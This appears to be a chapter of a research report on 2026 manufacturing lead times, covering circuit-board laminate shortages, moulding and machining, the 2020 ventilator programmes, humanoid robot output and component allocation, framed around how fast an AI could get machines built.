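### The shortage, from glass fabric upward

A board factory depends on a chain of suppliers. Glass makers spin yarn, weavers turn it into fabric, and laminate makers soak the fabric in resin and press it together with copper foil. The most common grade, FR-4, is glass fabric in epoxy resin. Boards for very fast signals need low-loss laminate, which absorbs less of the signal and requires special glass, resin and foil.

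AI servers have increased demand for all of these. A typical board has about 12 layers, while one in an AI server has 40 to 60 or more, according to figures from the Global Electronics Association, a trade body, in Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). Each layer needs glass, resin and copper, so demand for material has grown faster than the number of boards.

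Glass fabric is probably the tightest supply constraint. Didrik Bech, a board member of the Norwegian circuit board supplier Confidee, said that the world had only five to seven major producers and that he expected no additional capacity before late 2027 (Dahlgren, *AI data centres are consuming PCBs*, 2026). Two other circuit board suppliers, Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik, expected no significant easing of the glass fabric shortage before 2028 (Evertiq, *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity*, 2026).

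The shortage spread to ordinary boards because producers can move capacity to more profitable grades. According to Dahlgren's *NCAB warns PCB supply chain is facing a structural reset* (2026), makers of standard glass were converting production to low-loss yarn, and copper foil makers were prioritizing the very smooth foil that fast signals need. The Swedish supplier NCAB also identified a shortage of 1080, a thin prepreg. NCAB later reported on the trade-fair site PCIM that all types of prepreg were affected.

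Some of the pressure was unrelated to AI. In an article on NCAB, Dahlgren reports that the Saudi company SABIC supplies about 70% of the world's high-purity PPE resin, a laminate ingredient with no substitute, and that disruptions at its Jubail complex threatened supplies. China had also restricted exports of sulfuric acid, which board factories need in very pure form.

In March 2026, the German manufacturer ILFA said in Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend as material shortages and AI demand strain supply* that lead times for standard FR-4 laminate from major suppliers had risen from a few days to around four weeks, and those for some advanced materials had reached 140 days. Many board factories in Europe and Asia had backlogs of three to four months. Laminate lead times and factory backlogs measure different delays. A factory with FR-4 in stock could still start a board at once, and waiting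 for FR-4 would explain only part of a four-month backlog.

Lead times for boards with many layers are 16 to 20 weeks or more, according to Evertiq's report on a November alert from the Global Electronics Association, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). Bookings rose 56.1% in the year to September, while shipments rose only 13.3%. The association expected the shortage to last at least through the first half of 2027, with no meaningful relief before mid-2028. New board factories are opening in Asia, but they need the same scarce materials.

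Monthly figures from the Global Electronics Association show North American manufacturers falling further behind on orders. *North American PCB Orders Surge as September Shipments Fall 6.4%* (2026) gives the book-to-bill ratio, the value of new orders divided by the value of shipments, as 1.77. *North American PCB Industry Posts Strong Year-Over-Year Growth in October* (2026) gives it as 1.60 a month later. At 1.60, each month of orders adds about 18 days' worth of shipments to the backlog.

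Some of those orders may not reflect real demand, because buyers in a shortage order early and sometimes place the same order with two factories. The association advised against double-booking and said demand could fall in 2027 if buyers stop ordering early. The backlog still delays orders, but it could shrink quickly if buyers cancel.

### The 30-month wait

The longest lead time for circuit boards in the news is 30 months, which Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers* put in its headline in October. The figure comes from a Nikkei Asia report. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* points out that it is based on one unnamed supplier, who was describing some of its orders. The chairman of the Taiwanese board maker Unimicron had used the same figure a week earlier, but for production equipment.

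Waits of around two years have somewhat better support. A second supplier told Nikkei that it would not fill a new order until late 2028. Bech told Evertiq in July that a large Chinese manufacturer specializing in AI boards had warned customers that orders placed after 10 July would not be delivered before 2028, a wait of nearly 18 months. Neither company is identified, and TechRadar notes that suppliers benefit from talk of scarcity. Still, the statements agree well enough to suggest that some buyers of AI-grade boards face waits of one and a half to two years, though they are weak evidence of how long other buyers wait.

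Buyers outside AI also have trouble getting boards. An executive at an American PC maker told Nikkei that the company was struggling to get enough, even though PC shipments could fall again in 2027. TechRadar sees this as an allocation problem, because the buyer wants fewer boards than before and still can't get them. According to Dahlgren's article on NCAB, factories were choosing which customers to support and turning others away without worrying about lost revenue.

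### Small orders in late 2026

JLCPCB's notices are the most detailed source on what happened to small orders. In June, JLCPCB's *Notice Regarding Recent PCB Pricing and Capacity Allocation Measures* (2026) announced surcharges for large orders and warned that the company might limit their size. The company said its own material supply was stable and that it would keep prototype prices competitive whenever possible. On 3 August, JLCPCB (2026) dropped the surcharges on boards with one, two or four layers, saying material supply had eased.

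Three days later, JLCPCB added about five days to standard orders for boards with six or more layers while it expanded a production line (*Temporary Adjustments for Resin Plugging Process & 6+ Layer PCB Orders*, 2026). Expedited orders kept their usual times. The company expected the expansion to take about 15 days and announced the return to its normal schedule after 20, slightly later than planned.

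Other suppliers were less reassuring. MCL's undated *PCB Market Update* says many quick-turn jobs were taking two to three business days longer than before. Customers were moving orders to factories with material in stock, which lengthened those factories' queues for engineering review. ILFA had said in March that quick-turn production was becoming limited and that manufacturers were assessing such orders case by case. The manufacturer NextPCB describes standard boards with few layers as generally less affected, "but not immune".

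In the same month that JLCPCB reported easier supplies, Dahlgren's *PCB material shortage spreads to standard FR-4 as structural shift deepens* (2026) reported Confidee's view that the shortage had reached standard laminate. Both may be right, since JLCPCB buys in huge volumes and holds stock, while Confidee was particularly concerned about thicker laminates. Confidee also has reason to stress the shortage because it wants customers to order early, while JLCPCB has reason to play it down because it sells fast production.

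Factories probably still ship most small orders for simple boards within days in late 2026, though sometimes two or three days later than they did a year earlier. The evidence is limited to sellers' terms and notices, with no measured deliveries, and JLCPCB's last notice is from August. In November, NCAB's *PCB supply chain outlook* (2026) forecast no immediate improvement in supply.

### Why both waits exist at once

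A small order needs very little of the scarce laminate. Ten boards of 10 by 10 centimetres total a tenth of a square metre. The largest order mentioned in JLCPCB's August price notice is 1,000 square metres, equal to 10,000 of those small orders. A factory can therefore serve thousands of prototype customers from a small reserve of laminate while one large buyer waits for a delivery from the laminate maker.

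The two kinds of order also use different materials and machines. A two-layer FR-4 board doesn't need low-loss glass, a press or a laser drill. According to Dahlgren's article on NCAB, factories with AI contracts had made new laser drills effectively impossible to buy. Prototypes have their own production lines, so they don't wait behind server boards.

This works only while prototypes remain a small share of output. If an AI ordered ten thousand machines instead of ten, it would join the queue for large orders, and the 24-hour service would be no guide to the wait. The same is true of a single machine that needs scarce material. This supports Jones's 1999 objection, because AI servers use the boards that are hardest to get. A factory that already had the laminate might still be able to make one 40-layer prototype within weeks.

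### Which delays are hard

The table sorts these delays over a period of three months.

| Delay | Size | Quickest remedy | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing, plating and curing | Hours to days per board | A design with fewer pressing cycles | Hard, but short |
| Questions from the factory | 1–2 days each | Better checks before ordering and immediate replies | Soft |
| Added wait at quick-turn factories | 2–3 business days | An expedited order or another manufacturer | Soft |
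| Courier from China | 2–3 days | A local manufacturer | Mostly soft |
| Standard laminate out of stock | About 4 weeks | A factory with stock, or an equivalent laminate | Soft for small orders |
| Advanced laminate out of stock | 140 days or more | A redesign for a more common material | Depends on the circuit |
| Boards with many layers, in volume | 16–20 weeks to about 2 years | More glass fabric, resin and foil | Hard |

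Redesign is the remedy an AI could use best. The assembly company TStronic estimates that switching from ultra-low-loss laminate to a heat-resistant grade of FR-4 cuts delivery from six months to between six and ten weeks. Confidee advises customers to specify the properties they need instead of an exact material, so the factory can use any suitable laminate it has. An AI that could redo a layout overnight could design for the laminate in stock that week, which few human teams would bother to do.

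A circuit that needs low-loss material leaves less room for this. Slowing the signals or using fewer layers may produce a working board that no longer meets the customer's needs, and higher bids mostly change who gets the material. According to Dahlgren's article on standard FR-4, some laminate suppliers confirm a price only on delivery, and a board maker that refuses the price loses its allocation to the next buyer in the queue. A rich customer could get ahead of others by paying more, although the largest cloud companies are already bidding. For buyers as a whole, the delay will remain hard to shorten until producers make more glass fabric or demand for AI servers falls.

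## Contract manufacturing of mechanical parts and finished products

Besides circuit boards, most machines need housings, brackets, shafts and gears. Customers can order these online from contract manufacturers, which make products to other companies' designs. Many of these manufacturers also assemble finished goods. Ten copies of a part usually take days, but a hundred thousand can take months, largely because the manufacturer first has to make the tools that shape the part.

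### Six ways to make a part

Every method starts from a 3D model. Protolabs is an American company that specializes in fast, small batches of parts. In its *Digital MFG Guide*, it promises an automated quote within hours of uploading a model, at any time of day.

3D printing needs the least preparation because the printer builds the part from thin layers of resin, plastic or metal, without a special tool. According to Protolabs' *Lead Times*, most plastics take three days and metals five to ten. In 2024 the Belgian company Materialise offered some resin parts in 12 hours if the order arrived by noon. Those parts could be up to 600 mm long but only 75 mm tall, probably because taller parts need more layers, which are printed one at a time. Printed surfaces are often rough, and many parts are weaker between layers than along them.

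In computer-controlled (CNC) machining, a mill or lathe cuts the part from solid material after someone has planned the cutter's path and how to hold the block. Protolabs normally takes three days and can sometimes ship the same day, but more precise parts take longer. Its *Online CNC Machining Service for Custom Parts* lists one to three days for parts accurate to 0.13 mm, 4 to 15 days for 0.05 mm, and 5 to 20 days or more for 0.02 mm. Protolabs can mill parts up to 559 mm long in its own factories, and its partners can handle parts up to a metre long but need at least five days. Anodizing, which colours and hardens an aluminium surface, can add another five days.

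Sheet-metal work uses a laser to cut a flat sheet and a press to bend it. Protolabs offers this in three days, plus two for powder coating. A machine must be able to fold the shape from a sheet of even thickness, and the three-day service excludes sheets thicker than about 3 mm.

Casting means pouring or forcing molten metal into a mould. For sand casting, a foundry packs sand around a model of the part to form the mould. Some foundries now print the sand mould from the customer's file, which can cut the time to the first casting to a week or two. Die casting uses a reusable steel mould that typically takes two or three months to make. Forging squeezes hot metal into shape and produces very strong parts. A simple bar or ring needs only general-purpose tools, but a more complex shape such as a crankshaft needs its own hardened dies. Castings and forgings usually need machining wherever they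 have to fit another part.

| Method | What to prepare | Fastest | Usual | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 3D model | 12 hours | 3–10 days | Slow for each part; size of the printer |
| CNC machining | Cutting program, clamps | Same day | 3–15 days | Machine time for each part; hidden cavities |
| Sheet metal | Flat pattern, bending plan | 3 days | 5–7 days | Folded shapes of even thickness |
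| Injection moulding | Metal mould | 1 day for small parts | 2–8 weeks | Cost of the mould; thin, even walls |
| Casting | Pattern or steel die | 1–2 weeks | 1–3 months | Rough surfaces; internal pores |
| Forging | Hardened dies | A few weeks | 2–4 months | Simple shapes; size of the press |

The times for casting and forging are rough industry norms. The others come mostly from sellers' published terms.

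### Why a mould takes weeks and a part takes seconds

An injection mould consists of two metal halves with a hollow between them in the shape of the part. Its designer makes the hollow slightly larger than the part, because plastic shrinks as it cools, and tapers the walls so that the part will slide out. The mould also needs channels for molten plastic and cooling water. A machine shop then cuts the hollow. A round cutter can't make a sharp inside corner, so the shop burns out such details with electric sparks, using an electrode that it first machines to the right shape. Toolmakers polish the metal, harden it if it is steel, and fit the halves together.

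The first parts out of a mould often warp or show dents, so toolmakers correct the mould and try again. They prefer to leave too much metal at first because removing more is easy, while adding it back requires welding.

Once the mould is right, it can be used repeatedly without further cutting. For each part, the moulding machine closes the two halves, injects plastic within a second or two, waits for it to harden and pushes the part out. Cooling takes most of the cycle, and the cooling time rises with the square of the wall thickness. A 2 mm wall of common plastic needs roughly 7 seconds to cool, and a 4 mm wall needs about 28.

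According to the moulding company ZetarMold, making the mould takes 60–70% of a 4-to-12-week project, and using aluminium, which is easier to cut than steel, shortens that step by 40–50%. Texas Injection Molding's *Rapid Injection Molding* gives two to five weeks for aluminium moulds and six to eight or more for steel ones. Other sellers promise much shorter times. Fictiv's *Custom Injection Molding* offers first samples from a steel mould in as little as two weeks, and Xometry's *What is your expected delivery time* offers them in five business days with a quick-turn service. Protolabs can cut its time for a mid-sized part from 15 days to 3. These faster services probably suit simple parts best, but they suggest that much of the normal wait comes from queues and approvals.

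A customer who needs parts quickly can also 3D-print the mould. Stratasys, which makes 3D printers, recommends this for small batches but acknowledges that printed moulds won't replace hardened steel for large batches.

### Ten parts or a hundred thousand

Suppose a customer wants a palm-sized plastic housing. A printing service delivers the first parts in three days, and each of its printers can make 100 housings a day. An aluminium mould with one cavity takes 21 days to make, and a steel mould with four cavities takes 49. Both moulds run day and night on a 30-second cycle, so the aluminium mould yields 2,880 housings a day and the steel mould 11,520.

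| Method | 10 housings | 100,000 housings |
|---|---|---|
| One printer | 3 days | About 1,000 days |
| 50 printers | 3 days | About 20 days |
| Aluminium mould, one cavity | 21 days | 56 days |
| Steel mould, four cavities | 49 days | 58 days |

Ten printed housings arrive weeks before either mould is ready, although moulding ten takes only five minutes. A single printer is far too slow for 100,000. The steel and aluminium moulds would finish an order of about 108,000 housings at the same time, and the steel mould is faster for anything larger. Checking and approving samples would add one or two weeks with either mould.

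The fastest way to get 100,000 housings in this example is to hire 50 printers. Few companies would do this, because each printed part costs far more than a moulded one, but a customer who cared only about time might. That customer could also sell the first printed units before the mould was finished. Customers can therefore avoid the wait for a mould if the part can be printed, but not if it needs the finish, strength or material of a moulded one.

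### From prototype to volume

A company usually makes three trial builds of a product before starting full production. Each build commonly takes one to three months, though practice varies. Most of that time goes to waiting for parts, testing and correcting faults.

The engineering validation build tests whether the design works. The company makes perhaps a few dozen units, often with printed or machined housings, and measures heat, battery life and how the circuits behave. The design validation build uses parts from the production moulds, typically in one or two hundred units. Engineers drop some, soak some, and send others to laboratories for certification. In the production validation build, the factory's own workers make several hundred units on the production line at close to the intended speed. The product should no longer be changing by then, and most faults that turn up are in the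 factory.

The second build needs real moulds, so a company that orders them after the first build waits six to eight weeks between the two. Ordering the moulds earlier shortens the wait, but a design change may make them unusable. This is one of the easier places to spend money to save time, and a customer with several plausible designs could order moulds for all of them.

Factories also need test fixtures, which hold each unit and check it in seconds. An engineer might take an hour to check a prototype. Nobody can finish a fixture until the positions of the connectors and test points are final. Certification adds laboratory time, and some customers want proof that the manufacturing process is repeatable. In the car industry, that proof is a standard set of documents, which adds 11 days to a moulding order at Protolabs.

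Yield, the share of units that pass their tests, can limit output even when the line otherwise works. If assembly takes 50 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, only about 61% of units come off the line without a fault, compared with 95% if each step goes right 99.9% of the time. Until yield reaches that higher level, skilled people who could be speeding up the line are diagnosing faulty units instead. New workers make more mistakes at first, so hiring quickly to raise output can lower the yield.

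Better design can probably shorten all three builds, and an AI that found most faults in simulation might combine two of them. But some tests take a fixed time, such as a 1,000-hour endurance test, which lasts almost six weeks.

### The ventilator programmes of 2020

Governments removed many of these delays at once in spring 2020, when they feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators. Funding was plentiful, officials were easy to reach, and car factories were idle.

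| Programme | Start | First units | Final volume | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and Ventec | 17 March | Mid-April | 30,000 by 31 August | Ventec's existing technology |
| Ford and GE | Announced 30 March | Production due from 20 April | 50,000 by 28 August | Licensed from Airon |
| UK, Penlon's ESO2 | Government appeal in mid-March | Approved 15 April | 11,683 by 5 July | Combination of three existing devices |

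General Motors first spoke to Ventec, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, on 17 March. According to Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April*, a GM team flew there two days later. On 20 March GM contacted its suppliers, and within 72 hours it had a plan for sourcing every part. Crews began preparing a factory in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March, two weeks before the government awarded the contract. Hospitals received the first ventilators about a month after GM and Ventec first spoke.

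The first units took a month, but reaching volume production took longer. GM planned to ship about 600 units in April and just under half the order by the end of June, leaving the rest for the last two months. It finished on schedule. General Motors (2020) put the time for the whole order at 154 days, which is correct if counted from 30 March. Counted from the first call, the order took 167 days.

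Ford and GE chose a simpler ventilator that runs on air pressure and needs no electricity. Police Magazine reported at the time that its designer, Airon, had been making three a day in Florida and that Ford planned to make 7,200 a week. Ford (2020) expected to finish 50,000 within 100 days, but it took 151. Ford could open its own factory to the work within weeks, but a spokeswoman explained in TTNews's *Ford Ends Ventilator Production After Making 50,000* that about a third of the parts had to come from new suppliers, who needed time to increase output.

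Ford also avoided the normal approval process of the FDA, the American medical regulator. The Henry Ford museum's *pNeuton Model A-E Pneumatic Ventilator, 2020* transcribes the label on a ventilator in the museum's collection, including the words "Not cleared or approved by US FDA".

### Inside the British programme

The best account of what slowed production comes from Penlon, a maker of anaesthesia equipment near Oxford. In *Witness Statement of Mary Patricia Ryan, Penlon Limited* (2025), Ryan told Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that Penlon's engineers built a working desktop model in five days by combining three of the company's approved devices. The government chose it on 21 March, and the regulator authorized it for emergency use on 15 April. Such approvals can normally take 18 to 24 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number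 of ventilators* (2020). The regulator's staff dealt with Penlon almost daily and cut that time by a factor of at least twenty.

Penlon had been making 500 to 700 ventilators a year before a consortium of car, aircraft and engineering companies helped it reach a peak of about 400 a day. Penlon averaged about 144 a day between approval and the last shipment. Smiths' *VentilatorChallengeUK marks the end of the consortium* (2020) reports that the consortium's members, who also made an existing Smiths ventilator, set up seven new production sites and trained 3,500 assemblers.

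Ryan describes several problems that slowed the ramp-up. The original target of 30,000 machines required 11.4 million parts from 88 suppliers, and part shortages continued throughout. Skilled workers were hard to find. Penlon recorded each device's history on paper, and so many forms had errors or gaps that the paperwork became a bottleneck until the company replaced it with tablets. The number of people on its site rose from about 100 to 500, and all of them needed training, access cards and somewhere to eat while keeping two metres apart.

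Ford lent the consortium headsets that let Penlon's engineers diagnose problems at other factories without travelling. An AI without hands could guide workers in the same way, and could watch every workstation at once.

Speed also led to rework. As doctors learned more about the disease during the spring, the health service wanted a breathing mode that the new ventilators lacked. Between October and December 2020, Penlon and 120 contract workers upgraded all 11,683 ventilators in a temporary factory inside a warehouse. Careful design work in March could hardly have prevented this, because doctors did not yet know enough about the disease.

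The British government ordered four ventilator designs, all based on existing ones. According to the National Audit Office, the government had supported 17 candidates and thought five other new products could have met the standard with more time. Of the £277 million it expected to spend in total, £113 million was for designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators it never bought. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert concluded that scaling up existing designs had worked better than starting new ones with talented teams who had no ventilator experience.

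The programme delivered only about 200 ventilators in time for the first peak in mid-April. The health service managed with the machines it already had because far fewer patients needed them than planners had feared.

These programmes are good evidence that a determined government can start producing a known device of a few hundred parts within about a month and make tens of thousands within five months. They are weaker evidence of what a private customer could do. GM's contract gave its order legal priority over others, under a law that could also force suppliers to sell it parts (Michigan Public (2020)). The British government agreed to cover the companies' legal risks. But lockdowns and a collapse in air freight made the work harder, so money and priority might achieve more in a normal year.

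### A wartime conversion

Aircraft took longer. In January 1942, soon after the United States entered the Second World War, General Motors formed the Eastern Aircraft Division from five East Coast plants that had made cars and car parts. The division was to build two naval aircraft that Grumman had designed and was already producing, the Wildcat fighter and the Avenger torpedo bomber. Grumman supplied sample aircraft held together with temporary fasteners so the carmakers could take them apart and learn how they fitted together.

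Eastern had a finished design, a cooperative designer and a wartime government as its customer, but its first Wildcat flew only at the end of August, seven months after the division began. The division took about two years to reach high volume, and it built most of its roughly 13,000 aircraft in 1944 and 1945. Workers had to learn to rivet thin aluminium, and the plants needed jigs, large frames that hold the pieces in position during assembly, whereas making a ventilator requires far less of this training and tooling.

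An AI might shorten this by designing the jigs and writing the instructions within days. The factories would still have to build the jigs, which in 1942 meant competing with every other arms maker for the same machine tools.

### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots are a harder case because their makers are increasing output while still changing the design. They also matter more to the industrial explosion, which depends on robots that can do factory work.

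Tesla offers the clearest comparison of planned and actual output. In March 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla hoped to make about 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year, but it made far fewer. In May 2026 Tesla stopped building its two oldest car models at Fremont, California, and converted their line to Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually 20,000.

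A tenfold rise within months is fast, and like GM's, it took place in a converted car factory. But most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing and training, and they are not the version that Tesla plans to sell. Tesla has struggled with fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality drops at higher volumes. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, on which Lambert's account relies, also reports problems with automated equipment. In October Tesla described Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target (EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026)). It now aims to deliver to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

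Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. AgiBot, the largest, built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and about 15,000 more in the next nine months, reaching 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, raised its 2026 shipment plan for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, but delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, as 杨 reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). To meet the plan, it would have to ship about 4,000 in the second half.

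Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100, another of more than 22,000 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research company IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026)). The head of another Chinese industry body put shipments from China at more than 40,000 (廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026)). Some counts may include wheeled or very small robots that others leave out. The industry bodies also have more reason than the research companies to prefer a high number.

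Robot shipments are clearly growing. IDC's percentage implies about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025. Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of that year (DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026)).

Much of this output is of little use for making more machines. By Counterpoint's breakdown, over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and 13% went to manufacturing, which would be roughly 2,900 robots. Small robots that dance at events are also easier to build than robots that have to grip parts all day without breaking, so AgiBot's production ramp is only partly comparable with Tesla's.

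### Which delays money can remove

The table sorts these delays over one month and over one year.

| Delay | Within one month | Within one year |
|---|---|---|
| Mould for a small batch | Soft: print or machine the part | Soft |
| Steel moulds, casting dies and forging dies | Mostly hard where the part needs them | Soft |
| Trial builds of a new product | Hard | Partly soft: order tools early and overlap the builds |
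| Endurance tests | Hard at six weeks | Hard, but short |
| Approval of a medical device | Hard without emergency powers | Soft only if the regulator cooperates |
| Hiring and training | Partly soft with experienced partners | Soft |
| New suppliers of ordinary parts | Hard in volume | Soft |
| Parts that nobody makes reliably yet | Hard | Uncertain |

Most of these rows hardly apply to making one or ten machines, because the customer can print or machine the parts within days and accept a few faults that would be unacceptable in a product for sale. Nearly all of them apply at 10,000 machines, and the ventilator programmes suggest that even an existing design with government backing would take several months.

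An AI's design ability would matter most for the parts in the last row. Robot hands have delayed Tesla even though it has money, engineers and its own factories. If a better hand needed fewer small parts, ordinary suppliers might be able to make it in volume within months, but someone would still have to run it long enough to find out whether it breaks.

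## Buying components and moving them

A contract manufacturer can make a board or a housing to order, but most devices also need chips, capacitors, connectors and motors that only specialized factories produce. If a distributor has these parts in stock, they usually arrive within days. Otherwise the buyer waits for the factory to make them, which in late 2026 can take more than a year.

### In stock or still to be made

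Factories make small parts by the million, but distributors sell them in quantities as small as ten. A distributor buys reels that typically hold several thousand parts, cuts off the length a customer needs and charges more for each part. Large distributors such as DigiKey and Mouser usually ship stocked parts on the day of the order. Their websites show stock levels, so software can check every line of a bill of materials within minutes.

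If a chip has 3,000 units in stock and a factory lead time of 40 weeks, an order for ten arrives in two or three days, but an order for 10,000 takes most of a year to complete. News reports on shortages usually quote the factory lead time, so they are a poor guide to how long a prototype will take.

### One missing part

Assembly has to wait for the last part to arrive. A factory can sometimes solder everything else and add a missing chip by hand later, but the device probably won't work until then. The number of different parts matters more than the total number of parts, because 200 identical capacitors come off the same reel.

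Suppose a design uses 100 different parts, and each independently has a 99% chance of being in stock. The chance that all of them are in stock is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such designs would have to wait for at least one part.

If every part has one substitute with its own independent 99% chance of being available, a part and its substitute are both missing once in 10,000 cases, and the chance of a complete set rises to 99%. If only 90 of the parts have substitutes, the chance is about 90%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the other ten. Those ten are likely to be processors, radios and specialized sensors. Several companies make interchangeable resistors, but a processor from another company usually needs a new layout and new software.

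However, it is unrealistic to assume that a part and its substitute run out independently, because they often depend on the same materials or factories, and buyers who can't get the original try to buy the substitute. If the substitute is unavailable half the time that the original is, the chance of getting all 100 parts falls from 99% to 61%. A general shortage also makes all parts harder to find at once. If each part had a 95% chance of being available and no substitute, a buyer would find all 100 less than 1% of the time.

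The shortages of 2026 are connected. Sourceability's *Q2 2026 Lead Time Report Highlights* (2026) describes demand from AI data centres spreading from graphics processors to storage and power chips, and then to connectors, capacitors and relays. Buyers made the shortages worse by stocking up. Liu's *MCU lead times stretch, but industry holds the line* (2026) reports that customers brought orders forward in the first half of the year as prices rose, and that urgent orders increased.

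### Factory lead times in 2026

Sourceability's *Q2 2026 Lead Time Report* (2026) lists lead times by manufacturer for most classes of component. The table shows June lead times from the fastest manufacturer to the slowest, with later reports beside them.

| Component | June 2026 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory (DRAM) | 20–52 weeks, mostly on allocation | – |
| Storage chips (NAND flash) | 14–52 weeks | – |
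| Analog chips | 6–40 weeks | Six months for some Analog Devices products (July) |
| Microcontrollers | 6–42 weeks | Over a year at STMicroelectronics (September) |
| Programmable logic chips | 12–52 weeks | – |
| Power transistors (MOSFETs) | 8–52 weeks | 270 days (July) |
| Ceramic capacitors | 10–32 weeks | Nearly 40 weeks for some high-specification types (August) |
| Polymer tantalum capacitors | 18–50 weeks | – |
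| Connectors | 1–32 weeks | – |
| Power supplies | 28 weeks | – |

Microcontrollers are small processors that control devices from toys to factory machines. Microchip quoted six to eight weeks for its simplest ones, while STMicroelectronics quoted 32 weeks, so a design that can use either can avoid the longer wait. Some of the figures are rough. Sourceability gives 28 weeks for all seven makers of power supplies, which looks more like one estimate for the whole class than seven separate quotes. Sourceability also sells components, so it benefits when customers order early.

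Later reports mostly describe longer lead times. Liu (2026) reports in *Analog IC supply squeeze intensifies, ADI extends lead times* that Analog Devices told customers to order at least six months ahead. In the same month, a distribution source put lead times for STMicroelectronics microcontrollers at 52 weeks (Liu (2026), in *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*). By September, those lead times reportedly exceeded a year, and supply was likely to stay tight through 2027 (Liu (2026), in *STMicro lead times top 1 year, boosting Taiwan chip makers*). An increase from 32 weeks to more than 52 in three months is possible, but the sources may be describing different products.

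Rush orders lengthened the standard lead time for power devices from 180 to 270 days, according to Liu (2026), in *AI server demand tightens power device supply as lead times stretch*. Among ceramic capacitors, only some high-capacitance types for AI servers had lead times approaching 40 weeks, while lead times for mainstream types remained fairly stable (Wang, 2026, *AI server demand pushes high-end MLCC lead times toward 40 weeks*).

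Average lead times have moved less than these extremes. TechInsights' *Automotive Semiconductor Lead Times Climbed Again in Q1 2026* (2026) found that the average for car chips rose by nearly two and a half weeks in the first quarter, to its highest since 2023. Accuris' *the slow burn becomes a flash point* reported that lead times for the slowest chip categories jumped to 40 weeks in March, after 20 to 25 weeks through most of 2025, while those for the slowest passive components (such as resistors and capacitors) stayed at 20 weeks.

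The memory shortage has the clearest cause. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and I-Connect007 reports that producing it is taking capacity from ordinary memory. S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026) forecast that new factories would add significant supply only from 2027. The chairman of SK Hynix, a major memory maker, expects tight supply through 2030, though the company profits from high prices, which may bias this forecast.

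Larger processors are scarce too. Manufacturers surveyed for the Global Electronics Association's *The Supply Chain Is Tightening Again* named microprocessors and graphics processors among the shortages. In the survey, 64% of respondents reported limited availability or longer lead times, 44% said supply was worse in the second quarter than in the first, and 10% said it was better.

There has been little sign of relief since then. In October, TweakPC's *Chipkrise trifft auch Deutschland mit voller Wucht* reported that some parts in Germany took more than 52 weeks to arrive and that some customers received only part of their order. A survey released on 3 December by the industry association SEMI (2026) found that lead times for components and circuit boards were still getting longer. But companies are still getting many of the parts they need. The Taiwanese network equipment maker Zyxel complained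 of longer lead times and expensive memory, yet its third-quarter revenue was 20.8% higher than a year earlier (Jing, 2026, *AI squeezes chip component capacity as Zyxel flags longer lead times*).

### Motors, gears, bearings and magnets

A humanoid robot typically has a few dozen powered joints. Each usually needs a motor, bearings, a position sensor and a gear reducer, which turns the motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement.

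Industrial distributors stock ordinary bearings and small motors and ship them within days. A motor with custom windings usually takes one to three months. Many robot arms use strain-wave reducers, compact gears with a thin steel cup that flexes as it turns. Common sizes may arrive in a few weeks, but unusual ones can take two to six months. Neodymium magnets in standard shapes are available from stock, and custom shapes take one or two months. These lead times are rough industry norms and may be too optimistic for late 2026. Sourceability's June lead times were 5 to 40 weeks for position sensors and 26 to 30 weeks for image sensors.

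AgiBot's output suggests that suppliers can deliver such parts in volume. It built 15,000 robots in nine months, which would have needed about 450,000 sets of joint parts at around 30 joints per robot. But AgiBot had a known design and established suppliers. An AI with a new design could choose the same parts, though it would then have to compete with AgiBot for them.

### Why a rich customer may still wait

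When a part is on allocation, its manufacturer may favor customers who make long-term commitments over the highest bidder. In Evertiq's *Electronic components market* (2026), Jacek Małecki, who runs the Polish component supplier Best Supply, says a few global customers offer to reserve capacity for years, guarantee their orders and even pay for new factories. A manufacturer that accepts must decide which existing customers to supply less. By Małecki's figures, AI accounts for 0.2% of the range of semiconductor products but nearly half of their value.

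Sourceability reports that manufacturers have sold most of their capacity for the scarcest parts through 2028. A new customer can offer cash but has no order history, so manufacturers have little reason to trust its three-year forecast. They may also require a minimum order of one or more full reels and refuse cancellations.

An AI could offer to pay for several years of parts in advance. Manufacturers would find this attractive, and it might secure the AI a place in the queue for new capacity. But to supply the AI from existing capacity, a manufacturer would have to delay another customer, perhaps breaking a contract. Prepayment also can't shorten the months that a chip spends in production.

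An order for ten devices avoids most of this, though some distributors limit how many scarce chips each customer can buy.

### Brokers and counterfeits

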